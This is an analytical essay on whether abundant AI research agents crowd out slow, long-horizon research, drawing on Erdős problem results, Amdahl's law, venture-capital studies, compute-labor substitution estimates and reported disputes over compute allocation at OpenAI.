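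Some of the problems AI systems have solved were neglected. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the solved Erdős problems were obscure and needed only simple modifications of well-known techniques. OpenAI said in August that ten problems solved by Astra had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

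Neglect cannot explain all of these results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 problems, many of them through OpenAI's October release. Bloom had picked these problems for their difficulty, and most had received much attention for decades. A better explanation may be that specialists had studied these problems but overlooked a combination of known methods. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famously hard problem may be solved by a small change to an existing technique. Agents that can cheaply try many combinations will find some of the overlooked ones, and they can do so without spending long on any problem.

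OpenAI put more effort into a few problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* contrasts the single-prompt papers with the Navier–Stokes work, which used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that two of the October results also departed from the standard procedure. One of them concerns the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of compute.

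OpenAI spent heavily on some hard problems, but the Navier–Stokes effort lasted less than five days, which is weak evidence about a project that needs two years. To judge persistence, we would want to know whether OpenAI retried the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, and whether later attempts built on earlier ones. OpenAI has not published them. Sutherland wants it to, arguing that open science works that way. The failed attempts would also help anyone who wanted to continue where the model stopped.

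The same results bear on whether outsiders can pursue their own agendas. Epoch AI solved five hard problems for about the yearly cost of one researcher, which supports johnswentworth's view that they can. But Epoch AI used a pre-release version of Astra, and within weeks a model that no outsider could use had solved many more. The comparison isn't exact, because Epoch AI counted only solutions with a Lean proof, but the gap fits Ruthenis's worry that the best models may not be for sale.

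Abundant agents can also discourage slow work by people. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that a mere rumor of someone working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI effort to "flatten" it before the original project has matured. He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising directions (quoted in Willison 2026). A mathematician who spends five years developing a theory around one famous problem now risks having AI solve the problem in year two. The answer would come sooner, but the rest of the theory might never be developed.

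Bloom's test also begins with a precise question, but long-horizon research often has to find one first. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it much harder in his own work to discover the right intermediate statements than to prove them. Agent foundations is mostly still looking for the right statements, so the mathematical results are weak evidence of how well agents would advance it unaided. They do lend some support to Vladimir_Nesov's advice, because a person who turns a vague worry into a statement that a computer can check gives later agents the kind of task they already do well.

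### Work that has to happen in order

More agents shorten a project only where they can work at the same time. Let S be the years of work in which each step depends on the last, and P the years of work that a team can divide. With N equally fast workers, the project takes

S + P/N

years. Programmers know this as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. Here is an invented direction with two years of serial work and eight that a team can divide.

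| Agents | Speed compared with a person | Years to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | 10 |
| 10 | Same | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | Same | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | Four times as fast | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | Four times as fast, but half the serial time is waiting | 1.25 |

The first ten agents save more than seven years, while the next 990 together save less than ten months. After that, the work gets faster only if individual steps do, and agents cannot speed up waiting for a training run to finish or for data to arrive. Pure mathematics involves almost no such waiting, which may be one reason Astra could settle a question from 1931 in 27 hours. Agents would help less with the colleague's learning method, because he cannot design the next version until he has seen how the last one trained.

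Hurrying also costs money. In *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (1989), the management scholars Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool examined why companies cannot quickly buy what a rival has built up over years. They argue that a company that spends steadily on research for a given period gains more know-how than one that spends at twice the rate for half as long. They call this effect "time compression diseconomies". It arises from diminishing returns, since each further dollar spent on other inputs adds less when time is fixed. In their comparison, students in a two-year business course could not learn as much in one year even if they doubled every input except time.

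The earlier calculation for faster work assumed that doing the same experiments in half the time costs the same in total. If haste adds 30 percent to the total cost, the threshold for the compute-heavy bet at the old prices rises from 16 to 20.8 percent. The bet starts at 20 percent, so the hurried version is not worth starting. With labor at a tenth of its old price, the hurried version has a threshold of about 13.8 percent and is still worth starting. Cheap labor can therefore offset the cost of some haste, but not of extreme haste.

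Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the distinction to alignment in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He worries that some alignment work is serial, a chain of insights that extra researchers can't shorten. A project that yields ten researcher-years of useful alignment work but brings dangerous AI one month closer looks like a good trade if all alignment work is interchangeable, but it leaves one month less for the serial work.

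This gives people a further reason to start slow work early. Another commenter under Vladimir_Nesov's post, avturchin, gives the example of aging research, which is largely collecting data on very slow processes. If nobody takes a measurement in 2026, agents can't take it in 2030, however many there are. The case for starting early is weaker when the serial steps are only thinking. If agents think four times as fast as people, two years of human progress on a theory saves them only six months.

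The serial limit applies to each direction separately, so a laboratory can use abundant labor to pursue more directions at once. A thousand agents could not finish the new learning method in a week, but they could work on a hundred slow directions, with ten agents on each, if they didn't drop the ambitious aims for easier ones. At the list prices used earlier, the inference would cost about $300 million over two years, not counting the cost of experiments.

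## How cheap probes change what gets funded

Agents that could work on a hundred slow directions could also work on thousands of quick ones, and a laboratory can fund only some of this work. A direction that has produced nothing yet therefore now competes for money with more projects, many of which can produce a result within weeks.

### Ten quick projects and one slow one

A hypothetical laboratory has a fixed budget of $2 million a year. It can fund one slow project, which costs $1 million and is worth $1.5 million on average, and any of ten quick projects, which cost $500,000 each. The quick projects are worth $900,000, $800,000, $700,000, $600,000, $550,000, $500,000, $450,000, $400,000, $350,000 and $320,000. The laboratory does best by funding the slow project and the two most valuable quick ones.

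Then agents cut the cost of a quick project to $200,000. Most of the slow project's cost is compute, so it falls only to $950,000. The laboratory can now afford all ten quick projects, which together are worth $5.57 million. To keep the slow project, it would have to give up the five weakest quick ones, worth $2.02 million. It therefore drops the slow project, even though it costs less than before and is just as promising.

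Before agents, the slow project's budget could have funded only the third and fourth quick projects, worth $1.3 million. The slow project now has to beat a value 55 percent higher, which raises its stopping threshold far more than cheaper labor lowers it.

| | Before agents | Cheap agents | Cheaper agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one quick project | $500,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| Cost of the slow project | $1,000,000 | $950,000 | $950,000 |
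| Quick projects funded | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Slow project funded | Yes | No | Yes |
| Value of everything funded | $3.20 million | $5.57 million | $6.00 million |

In the last column, quick projects are so cheap that the laboratory funds the slow one again. It drops the three weakest quick projects, worth $1.07 million, which leaves exactly enough money for the slow one. Cheap probes crowd out slow work only while there are enough good ones to use up the budget. With a fixed list of ten, a further fall in price ends the crowding out, but the crowding out can continue if agents also keep adding good projects to the list.

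The laboratory makes no mistake in this example, because it knows what every project is worth. In practice a manager has to guess, and quick projects soon provide results to guess from. Suppose she reviews the slow project every quarter and cancels it if any rival looks better. Each rival has a 5 percent chance of looking better, rightly or wrongly. With one rival at each review, the slow project has a 66 percent chance of surviving two years. With ten rivals at each review, it has a 2 percent chance. If she instead compared it with ten rivals once and then committed the money for two years, its chance would be 60 percent. (These figures treat the comparisons as independent. Real ones overlap, so the slow project's chances would be better than 2 percent.)

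### When startups became cheap to test

Venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies, face a similar choice, and the price of their probes dropped suddenly in 2006. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) examines how they responded.

Until Amazon began renting out storage and computing power in small amounts in 2006, an internet startup had to buy enough servers to handle a success that would probably never come. Renting made it much cheaper to find out whether anybody wanted the product. It did not make a large company cheaper to run, because renting costs more per unit than owning. Dropbox, for example, started in 2007 on Amazon's machines and moved to its own once it was big.

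Ewens and colleagues sorted startups by line of business. Eight lines benefited from rented computing, among them software, online retail and consumer information services. Another 19 benefited little, including drugs, medical devices, semiconductors and energy. They compared how funding changed in the two groups between 2002–2005 and 2006–2010, so that anything affecting both equally would cancel out. The sample included 8,961 startups and 2,815 investors.

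| Outcome | Change in the affected fields, relative to the others |
|---|---|
| Money in the first round of funding | 15 to 27 percent less |
| Chance that an investor takes a board seat | About 21 percent lower |
| Chance of further funding or an exit | 5.2 percentage points lower |
| Chance that the startup fails | 5.4 percentage points higher |
| Rise in valuation between the first two rounds | Nearly 20 percent larger |

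The figures for board seats, further funding and failure apply to investors who had made at least three investments before 2006. Across all investors, the changes were smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The evidence for quicker abandonment therefore comes from established investors who changed their habits. People in the industry call the new approach "spray and pray", in which investors put a little money into many startups, supervise them lightly and drop most of them.

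The savings came only at the start. Three years after their first funding, surviving startups in the affected fields had raised as much in total as those in other fields. The main results held when the researchers left out 2009, the worst year of the financial crisis, or companies connected with mobile apps.

A short model explains why cheaper tests led to more failures. An investor pays X for a first stage and, if the news is good, Y for a second. After good news, the startup has a probability s of becoming worth V. The investor should fund the first stage only if the probability of good news is at least

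X / (s × V − Y)

In the study's example, the first stage costs $4 million and the second costs $10 million. A startup that gets good news in the first stage has a 40 percent chance of being worth $100 million. Good news is therefore worth $30 million after paying for the second stage, so the investor needs at least a 13 percent chance of it to fund the first. If the first stage costs $2 million instead, a 7 percent chance is enough. Startups with a 7 to 13 percent chance of good news, which previously went unfunded, now get a first round. Most of them fail, but one that passes its first test rises sharply in value because investors thought it unlikely to pass.

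Surviving startups' valuations rose more in the affected fields than elsewhere, although the two valuations needed to measure the rise were available for only 1,066 startups. This difference would not have appeared if cheaper starts had simply let in worse startups with no greater chance of a large payoff. Investors in the affected fields also backed younger teams with less experience of founding companies. Both findings suggest that the extra money went largely to long shots.

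### A smaller share of a larger total

Complex technologies did not lose funding in absolute terms. In the 19 fields that gained little from rented computing, the number of startups getting their first funding rose from about 350 to 450 a year. In the eight affected fields it rose from about 375 to more than 700, so the 19 fields' share of newly funded startups fell from about 48 to 39 percent. Ewens and colleagues also examined how much money investors raised for their funds and found no evidence that the affected fields had crowded out the others.

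Within that total, fields differed widely. The study's counts work out to about 44 newly funded semiconductor startups a year before 2006 and 19 a year afterwards. Communications and networking fell from 47 to 34, but biopharmaceuticals rose from 87 to 113 and renewable energy from 9 to 43. These are numbers of startups, not amounts of money, and the study does not explain the differences. Cheap software startups may have drawn money away from semiconductors, but investors clearly kept funding some fields with slow tests.

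Cheaper tests can help even expensive projects get funded. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's start-up example, an investor can spend up to $8.9 million on an experiment if the next stage needs $11 million. Cutting the cost of the experiment by $3.4 million, to $5.5 million, lets the investor afford a second stage of up to $45 million, which is $34 million more. Their real-world example is nuclear energy, where investors began exploring new reactor designs because computer simulation became cheaper, even though a test reactor can cost $4 billion.

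Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf expect the opposite effect when money is scarce, because investors who can't raise more in the short run will move what they have from fields with expensive tests to fields with cheap ones. An AI laboratory that can't get more chips this year is in that position. Venture capitalists in 2006 could find more money, but if the total number of new startups had been fixed, the same fall in share would have left about a fifth fewer startups in the slow fields.

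A startup that loses one investor can also approach others, but a researcher whose laboratory cancels his project may have nobody else to ask, unless he leaves and can do the work with publicly sold models. On the other hand, rented servers lowered costs in only some fields and only at the start, while agents can save labor in every field and at every stage, so a slow theory project gains more from cheap agents than a drug company gained from cheap servers.

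Lighter supervision is likely to carry over from venture capital to research laboratories, because senior researchers, like venture capital partners, have limited time. If they start twice as many projects, they can give each one about half as much attention. The young teams that investors began to back after 2006 got less guidance than older ones, although they probably needed more.

Funding terms might change as well. An earlier version of the study, *Entrepreneurship and the Cost of Experimentation* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013), models two kinds of investor. A committed investor promises to pay for the second stage even if the first goes badly, and takes a larger stake in return. An uncommitted investor keeps the option to stop funding after the first stage. When the first stage becomes cheaper, that option becomes more valuable, and the riskiest projects move from committed to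 uncommitted investors, leaving committed investors with safer projects.

A laboratory could divide its work in the same way. Teams with guaranteed funding would then run its more cautious projects, while its boldest ideas would have to pass repeated reviews. This part of the study is theoretical and was still untested in the 2013 version.

### What agents propose when asked for ideas

How long crowding out lasts depends on what agents add to the list. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, collected 219,655 research ideas by giving each AI system five related papers and asking for something new. The systems used five language models and five frameworks for organizing an agent's work, ranging from a single request to a tournament between competing hypotheses. The ideas covered 155 research areas in 12 fields, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind.

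To compare the ideas, a program turned each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so texts about similar things get similar lists. The distance between two lists is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Within a research area, the average distance was 0.554 between two AI ideas and 0.599 between two human papers, so the AI ideas were about 7.5 percent less spread out. They were less spread out in every field except mathematics.

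The AI ideas also stayed closer to the papers they started from. Their average distance from the center of the five starting papers was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human-written papers that cited at least one of the five.

Only 10.5 percent of the ideas included a research question that was missing from the starting papers, while 90.4 percent included a new method. In a field with established tests, researchers can often try a new method on an old question within days, but for a new question they may first need to work out what would count as an answer. If agents inside laboratories propose the same mix, they will mostly suggest quick projects. This is only a plausible inference, because Tang and Yang did not estimate how long any idea would take to test.

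The choice of framework made a large difference. Ideas from a single request averaged a distance of 0.265 from the starting papers. Agent Laboratory, a framework that prompts its agents to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before", reached 0.382, a little below the human figure. But its ideas were the least spread out of all, at 0.541. They seem to have moved away from the starting papers in much the same direction each time.

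Mixing systems widened the range of ideas a little. The average distance was 0.570 between ideas from different models and 0.572 between ideas from different frameworks, which closes more than a third of the gap with human papers. A laboratory can therefore get a wider range of proposals by using more than one model, though this alone would not match the range people produce.

Measures like these capture a text's topic but not its quality or ambition. Two proposals can use almost the same words and differ in the one assumption that matters. A shared writing style might also make AI ideas look more alike than they are. Some of the human papers that cite a starting paper borrow only a method from it or mention it in passing, which would make people look more adventurous than they are. A narrow idea can also be a long-horizon bet, as with the colleague who has spent two years on a single question.

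Tang and Yang also tried to estimate quality by averaging the citations of the 20 human papers most similar to each idea. AI ideas scored 21 percent lower than later human papers. But when they tested this method on human papers, the scores had a correlation of only 0.155 with the papers' own citations. GPT-5.4, the strongest model they tested, scored about as well as people, although its ideas were even more concentrated than the other models' ideas. GPT-5.4 is older than the Astra model that solved the Erdős problems, so newer systems may behave differently.

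### When the quick wins run out

A list of variations on old questions gets worse as agents work through it. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot in an orchard. The robot picks low apples faster and more cheaply than a person, but it can't reach the high ones. Let h be the share of apples within its reach. The share of apples left on the tree is then

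h × e^(−aA − bB) + (1 − h) × e^(−bB)

A is the money spent on agents, B is the money spent on people, and a and b are the rates at which each kind of spending yields apples. Spending on agents appears only in the first term, so it can never clear the high branches.

This is why agents' gains do not add up across repeated runs. A second run searches places where the first has already found the gains. An agent may achieve as much as a person does in a week, but running it twice won't produce two weeks of progress. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that as of March 2026, agents could improve a well-studied piece of AI software by as much as a professional would in between a week and a month, though they call the evidence loose. After that, the agents stop making progress.

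The Erdős tests fit this picture, since trying again did not help with most of the problems.

The best plan in the model is to spend on agents first and switch to people when the next dollar earns the same from either. That happens when spending on agents reaches

A = (1/a) × ln[ h(a − b) / ((1 − h)b) ]

Suppose agents can make half of the possible discoveries, and find those ten times as fast per dollar as people do. If the discovery rate per million dollars is a = 1 for agents and b = 0.1 for people, the laboratory should switch from agents to people after spending $2.2 million on agents. By then the agents will have made 89 percent of the discoveries they can make.

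If agents then become ten times cheaper, the laboratory should switch after spending only $0.46 million. In this model, cheaper agents leave more money for other work because they finish the easy part sooner. Greater reach leaves less, because the laboratory would spend $3.6 million on agents before switching if they could reach 80 percent of the apples at the original price. Cheap labor alone would therefore crowd out slow work only briefly, but more capable labor could do so for longer.

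High apples overlap with long-horizon bets, but an apple is high only if agents can't find it, however long the search takes. Cunningham and Shetty suggest that most of the remaining apples in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, are near the top. Feedback in pretraining is slow, and it is expensive to learn whether a change will work at full scale. They present this as a rough sketch and have not measured it.

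There is some evidence that AI agents' findings are shallow. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent to improve the training of a small language model. In about two days it tried about 700 changes and kept around 20, which together sped up training by about 11 percent. Karpathy said the gains were real but did not amount to groundbreaking research.

A public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible has produced 77 records since 2024, four of them with the help of AI systems. Two of the AI contributions cut training time by about 1.2 and 0.9 percent. Muon, a method people developed during the contest, cut it by 21 percent. Other developers have since used Muon to train some of the largest openly available models.

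In *Does AI speed up research?*, Iyer concludes from the apple-picking model that AI lacks the taste to find groundbreaking ideas. The model can't support that conclusion because it assumes that some ideas are out of AI's reach. Judging whether they are, and for how long, requires evidence like Karpathy's experiment and the contest records, both of which predate newer AI models.

### How soon new quick wins arrive

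Each new generation of models can reach higher, which brings more quick wins. In the example at the original prices, agents can reach half the apples and the laboratory is about to switch. If a new model raises their reach to 60 percent, the laboratory should spend another $1.25 million on agents before switching.

A laboratory's budget before the next model arrives determines whether it gets to slower work. With $3 million, it can finish the quick wins and put the remaining $1.75 million into slower work. With $1 million, it is still working on the quick wins when the next model arrives. By this reasoning, running out of quick wins makes slow bets attractive again when laboratories have plenty of money relative to the new opportunities, or when models stop improving so quickly.

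Cunningham and Shetty quote Terence Tao on the Erdős problems. About 50 had been solved with the help of AI and some 600 remained, and he expected that the next big advance in models might solve a few more. The quick progress on Bloom's harder list this autumn suggests that the supply of quick wins in mathematics recovered within months.

Agents might even renew the supply of quick wins themselves. If the improvements they find make the next model better at finding improvements, they could keep finding new ones without human help. Cunningham and Shetty show that this works only if enough improvements are just beyond the agents' current ability. If there are enough, a laboratory might never run out of quick wins, and slow projects would have to compete with them indefinitely.

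Slow research can also create opportunities for quick improvements, which the model doesn't include. Adding a particular kind of shortcut connection to the contest's language model cut training time by 8 percent, and later record holders kept building on the idea. If the colleague's learning method worked, it would probably need hundreds of small adjustments, which agents could make. A manager who counts only the method's own gain therefore undervalues it, especially when her agents are running short of things to improve.

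When the manager's agents have little left to find, a slow project benefits only if the lull lasts long enough. If a new model appears every four months, about six will be released during the two years the colleague needs. His manager may agree to fund him during a lull, but unless she commits the money for the full two years, each release will give her new reasons to cancel.

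## Whether compute is what forces early abandonment

Even with a patient manager, a slow project that has to train models needs chips, and cheap agents don't make chips more plentiful. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 GPU-hours a month for slow work (a GPU-hour is one hour on one of the chips that train and run AI models), and each slow direction needs 500. The laboratory can keep only twenty directions going, even if it has a thousand idle agents.

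Agents can change how many directions fit in the 10,000 GPU-hours. If they design experiments well enough to cut each direction to 250 GPU-hours, forty fit. But they may also find quick projects worth half of the total, which would leave room for only ten directions at the original GPU-hours per direction. Whether compute forces a laboratory to give up early therefore depends on how well labor can substitute for experiments and on what else the chips could be used for.

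### What a hundred times the labor adds

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function. A common one is

Y = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, K is experiment compute and L is research labor. All three are measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The two halves give compute and labor equal weight at the start, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other.

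The *elasticity of substitution* is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If wages double relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will use 2^σ times as much compute per worker, which is four times as much when σ is 2 and about 1.4 times when σ is 0.5. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

Here is what happens when labor grows a hundredfold and compute stays fixed.

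| ρ | σ | Output | Output with unlimited labor | Value of one more unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 35 times | No limit | 4.0 times |
| 0 | 1 | 10 times | No limit | 10 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 times | 5.7 times | 6.8 times |
| −2 | 0.33 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |

At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the square root of K × L, so output rises tenfold. At ρ = −0.4, the labor term shrinks from 1 to 0.16. The average of 1 and 0.16 is 0.58, and raising that to the power −2.5 gives output of 3.9 times its old level. Even unlimited labor would only shrink the labor term to zero, raising output to 5.7 times its old level.

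Extra labor makes compute more valuable in every row, even where labor is a good substitute for it, because there are more ideas to test per chip. The increase is smallest at ρ = −2, where the added labor achieves almost nothing without more chips.

This looks bad for compute-heavy bets. The bet in the earlier worked example was not worth starting once compute cost about 2.2 times its old price, even with labor at a tenth of its old price. At ρ = −0.4, compute reaches that price before a laboratory has four times its old labor. With a hundred times the labor, the bet's compute bill rises from $0.8 million to about $5.4 million a year.

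But agents also speed up the bet itself. If it uses labor and compute the same way the average project does, its progress and the value of everything it uses both rise 3.9-fold, so its stopping threshold doesn't change. A slow direction becomes less worth continuing only if agents help it less than they help the projects competing for the same chips. The compute-heavy bet would be worth starting only if agents made success arrive about 2.8 times as fast. They might manage that if the delays came from bad code, but probably not if they came mostly from long training runs.

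(All this assumes that the laboratory values an extra unit of research as much as before. If it values each unit less as research becomes plentiful, the price of compute rises by less.)

### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024, before AI did much of the research. They took employee counts from a business database, and wages from financial statements, job postings and salary websites. They based the price of compute on rental rates for the chips each company probably had.

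σ is the percentage by which compute per employee should rise when wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of compute. They estimated it by comparing changes in compute per employee with changes in relative wages within each company over time. The estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had responded by shifting their spending toward it. If compute and labor had been complements, a growing share of spending would have gone to wages.

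Whitfill and Wu's other version counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, because experiments have to grow with the leading models to be informative about them. They calculated how many such experiments a company could run by dividing its research compute by the compute used to train its models. The price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies still shifted their spending toward compute, as they would if they couldn't replace experiments with people. The estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10, which is theoretically impossible but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labor without extra experiments would add nothing to research output.

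Both estimates are rough. The 95 percent ranges, which allow for guesswork in the data, extend down to about 1.3 for the first and up to about 0.7 for the second. The data contain no direct figures for research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. The first estimate fell to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements, when they calculated compute prices differently.

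Accounting for better algorithms pulls the first estimate of the elasticity toward 1 but can't push it below. Suppose wages rose tenfold relative to the price of compute while compute per employee rose 380-fold, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. If better algorithms also let each chip run ten times as many useful experiments, then effective compute per employee rose 3,800-fold and its price relative to wages fell a hundredfold. The elasticity is then 1.79. A hundredfold improvement in algorithms would make it 1.53. The version with frontier experiments doesn't change if algorithms improve experiments and final training runs equally.

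Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive in their September 2026 study of self-improvement. They would like laboratories to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. He takes it from an existing model of AI automation, whose values draw on studies of capital and labor in the wider economy. In Tadepalli's model, this elasticity (σ) measures how well AI researchers can replace human ones. The model includes compute for running AI researchers but not for running experiments, so his figure can't show whether agents can replace experiments.

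### Whether small tests can replace large ones

The two estimates differ on whether important experiments have to grow with the leading models. Whether they do could determine how long a slow research direction survives.

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI compute grows about 3.3-fold a year and that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Suppose the compute of the laboratory with twenty slow directions grows as fast as the world's stock. If each direction keeps needing 500 GPU-hours a month, the laboratory can run about 218 of them after two years. If each direction's tests must instead use a constant fraction of the compute used to train notable models, it can run only nine to fourteen. In the second case, the laboratory has to drop some directions for lack of compute, even though it has eleven times as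 much as before.

People who have worked at leading AI companies disagree about which case is closer. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five of them. The interviewer asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies that thought 30 times as fast, giving 900 times the labor. Most said the main limit would be the time experiments take to run. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute.

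The researchers Forethought consulted guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. In the production function with equal weights, 900 times the labor yields 30 times the output at σ = 1. The guesses are all below 30, so they imply that labor and compute are complements, with elasticities of roughly 0.5 to 0.93. That range falls between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. The conversion is loose because the researchers were not thinking in terms of this function. Forethought also found them through its professional contacts, so they may not be representative.

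The researchers also disagreed about how much agents could speed up a project's experiments by running them at smaller scale whenever possible. One expected a gain of only 5 percent, while another expected the experiments to go ten times as fast. Small experiments would gain the most from cheap labor, since writing the code often takes longer than running them.

Small tests may also be misleading. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which helps large language models but might not have improved early ones such as GPT-2. A laboratory that tried it only on small models could have abandoned it. Cunningham and colleagues cite one group's related estimate that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If some improvements show up only in large models, a long-horizon bet may look like a failure until somebody pays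 for a large test.

### Agents and experiments on the same chips

In Forethought's scenario, the AI copies had their own compute. In a real laboratory with a fixed number of chips, the agents have to share. If the agents on each slow direction use 125 GPU-hours a month, each direction needs 625 GPU-hours instead of 500, and the 10,000 available are enough for only sixteen directions.

That could easily be too low. At OpenAI's list prices, ten agents working on the new learning method would use about $1.5 million of inference a year, nearly twice the illustrative $0.8 million for the compute-heavy bet's experiments.

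The production function also shows how a laboratory should divide its chips. Suppose it starts with half of them running agents and half running experiments. Then agents improve, and each chip yields a times as much research labor as before. To get the most output, the laboratory should change the ratio of agent chips to experiment chips to

a^(σ − 1)

If a is 100 and σ is 0.71, the ratio falls to 0.27, so agents should get about 21 percent of the chips and experiments 79 percent. Better agents do their part of the work on fewer chips, which frees the rest for experiments. If σ is 2.58, agents should get more than 99.9 percent, leaving almost nothing for experiments. Better agents can therefore leave more compute for a slow direction's experiments if labor and experiments are complements, or less if they are substitutes.

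The only public figure on this comes from OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 statement that the share of research compute spent on running coding agents internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it cannot exceed 100 percent. A rise from 0.01 to 1 percent would have taken almost nothing from experiments, while a rise from 0.5 to 50 percent would have taken about half of their share. OpenAI did not say which is closer.

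The hundredfold rise may reflect agents replacing people rather than experiments. When a laboratory gives agents the coding that its employees used to do, its inference bill rises even if it runs as many experiments as before.

### Where the compute goes

Laboratories already use most of their research compute for work other than training the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their spending when they went public.

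| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A final training run produces a model that the company releases. The other 77 to 90 percent goes to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Very little of it could be long-horizon research, because this category includes an overnight comparison of eight learning rates and a trial run three weeks before a product launch as well as a two-year project.

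The percentages are uncertain too. Denain and Wu had to estimate what each final run cost. A single video model accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's final training compute, and without that model family the company's share would be about 12 percent. For OpenAI, Epoch AI relied on press reports of documents shown to investors, which included projections for the last quarter of 2024. The reports separated "training" from "research" compute, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes them, so Epoch AI added the two.

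Even so, a modest slow project would take up little of a large company's budget. One percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 was worth $50 million, enough to pay for the compute of more than sixty bets like the one in the worked example, at $0.8 million each. OpenAI could have afforded such a project, so if it had dropped one, it would have been because its leaders preferred another use for the chips.

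Large tests cost far more. Epoch AI estimates that the final run for GPT-4.5 used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per chip-hour, even the low end of both ranges comes to about $170 million. A test at a tenth of that scale would cost $17 million, more than twenty times the compute-heavy bet's yearly compute bill. A research direction can therefore continue for years on a negligible amount of compute and then stop when it needs its first expensive test.

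### The dispute at OpenAI

There is one well-reported case of researchers saying they could not get that compute. In February 2026 the Financial Times spoke to ten current and former OpenAI employees, who said the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. The story also appeared in The Irish Times as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*.

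Researchers at OpenAI apply to senior executives for computing "credits". Several people close to the company said that, in the preceding months, researchers who didn't work on language models were often refused credits or given too few to validate their research. One person said OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models. A former senior employee said the company was somewhat willing in theory to support other research, but that getting resources for it was very difficult.

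Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's compute and investment, and that hundreds of projects started by researchers were exploring long-horizon questions beyond any single product. He also said that putting research into use strengthens it because feedback arrives faster.

Chen and his critics may be counting different things. A five-year effort to make language models reason better is long-term research to Chen, but it doesn't help someone who wants to replace language models. There could also be hundreds of projects, many with too little compute for a decisive test. The spending figures don't resolve the disagreement because they don't separate long-horizon research from other experiments. The employees spoke anonymously and some had left unhappy, Chen was defending his company, and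 neither side published numbers.

The most prominent person to leave was Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models. He left in January 2026 after seven years because he wanted to work on continuous learning, the same problem the colleague in the hypothetical laboratory is trying to solve.

People close to Tworek said that OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more computing power and staff, which ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. But people familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing design of language models was more promising. On that account, Pachocki was making a scientific judgment about where to allocate compute.

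At the old prices, the compute-heavy bet has a stopping threshold of 16 percent. If one scientist gives it a 25 percent chance of working and another gives it 10, the first would fund it and the second would not. If compute cost nothing, the threshold would be 8 percent and both would fund it, although they would still disagree about the science. Scarce compute can therefore lead to a bet being cancelled over a disagreement that would not otherwise affect funding. But if the second scientist gave the idea only a 5 percent chance, they would not fund it even if compute were free.

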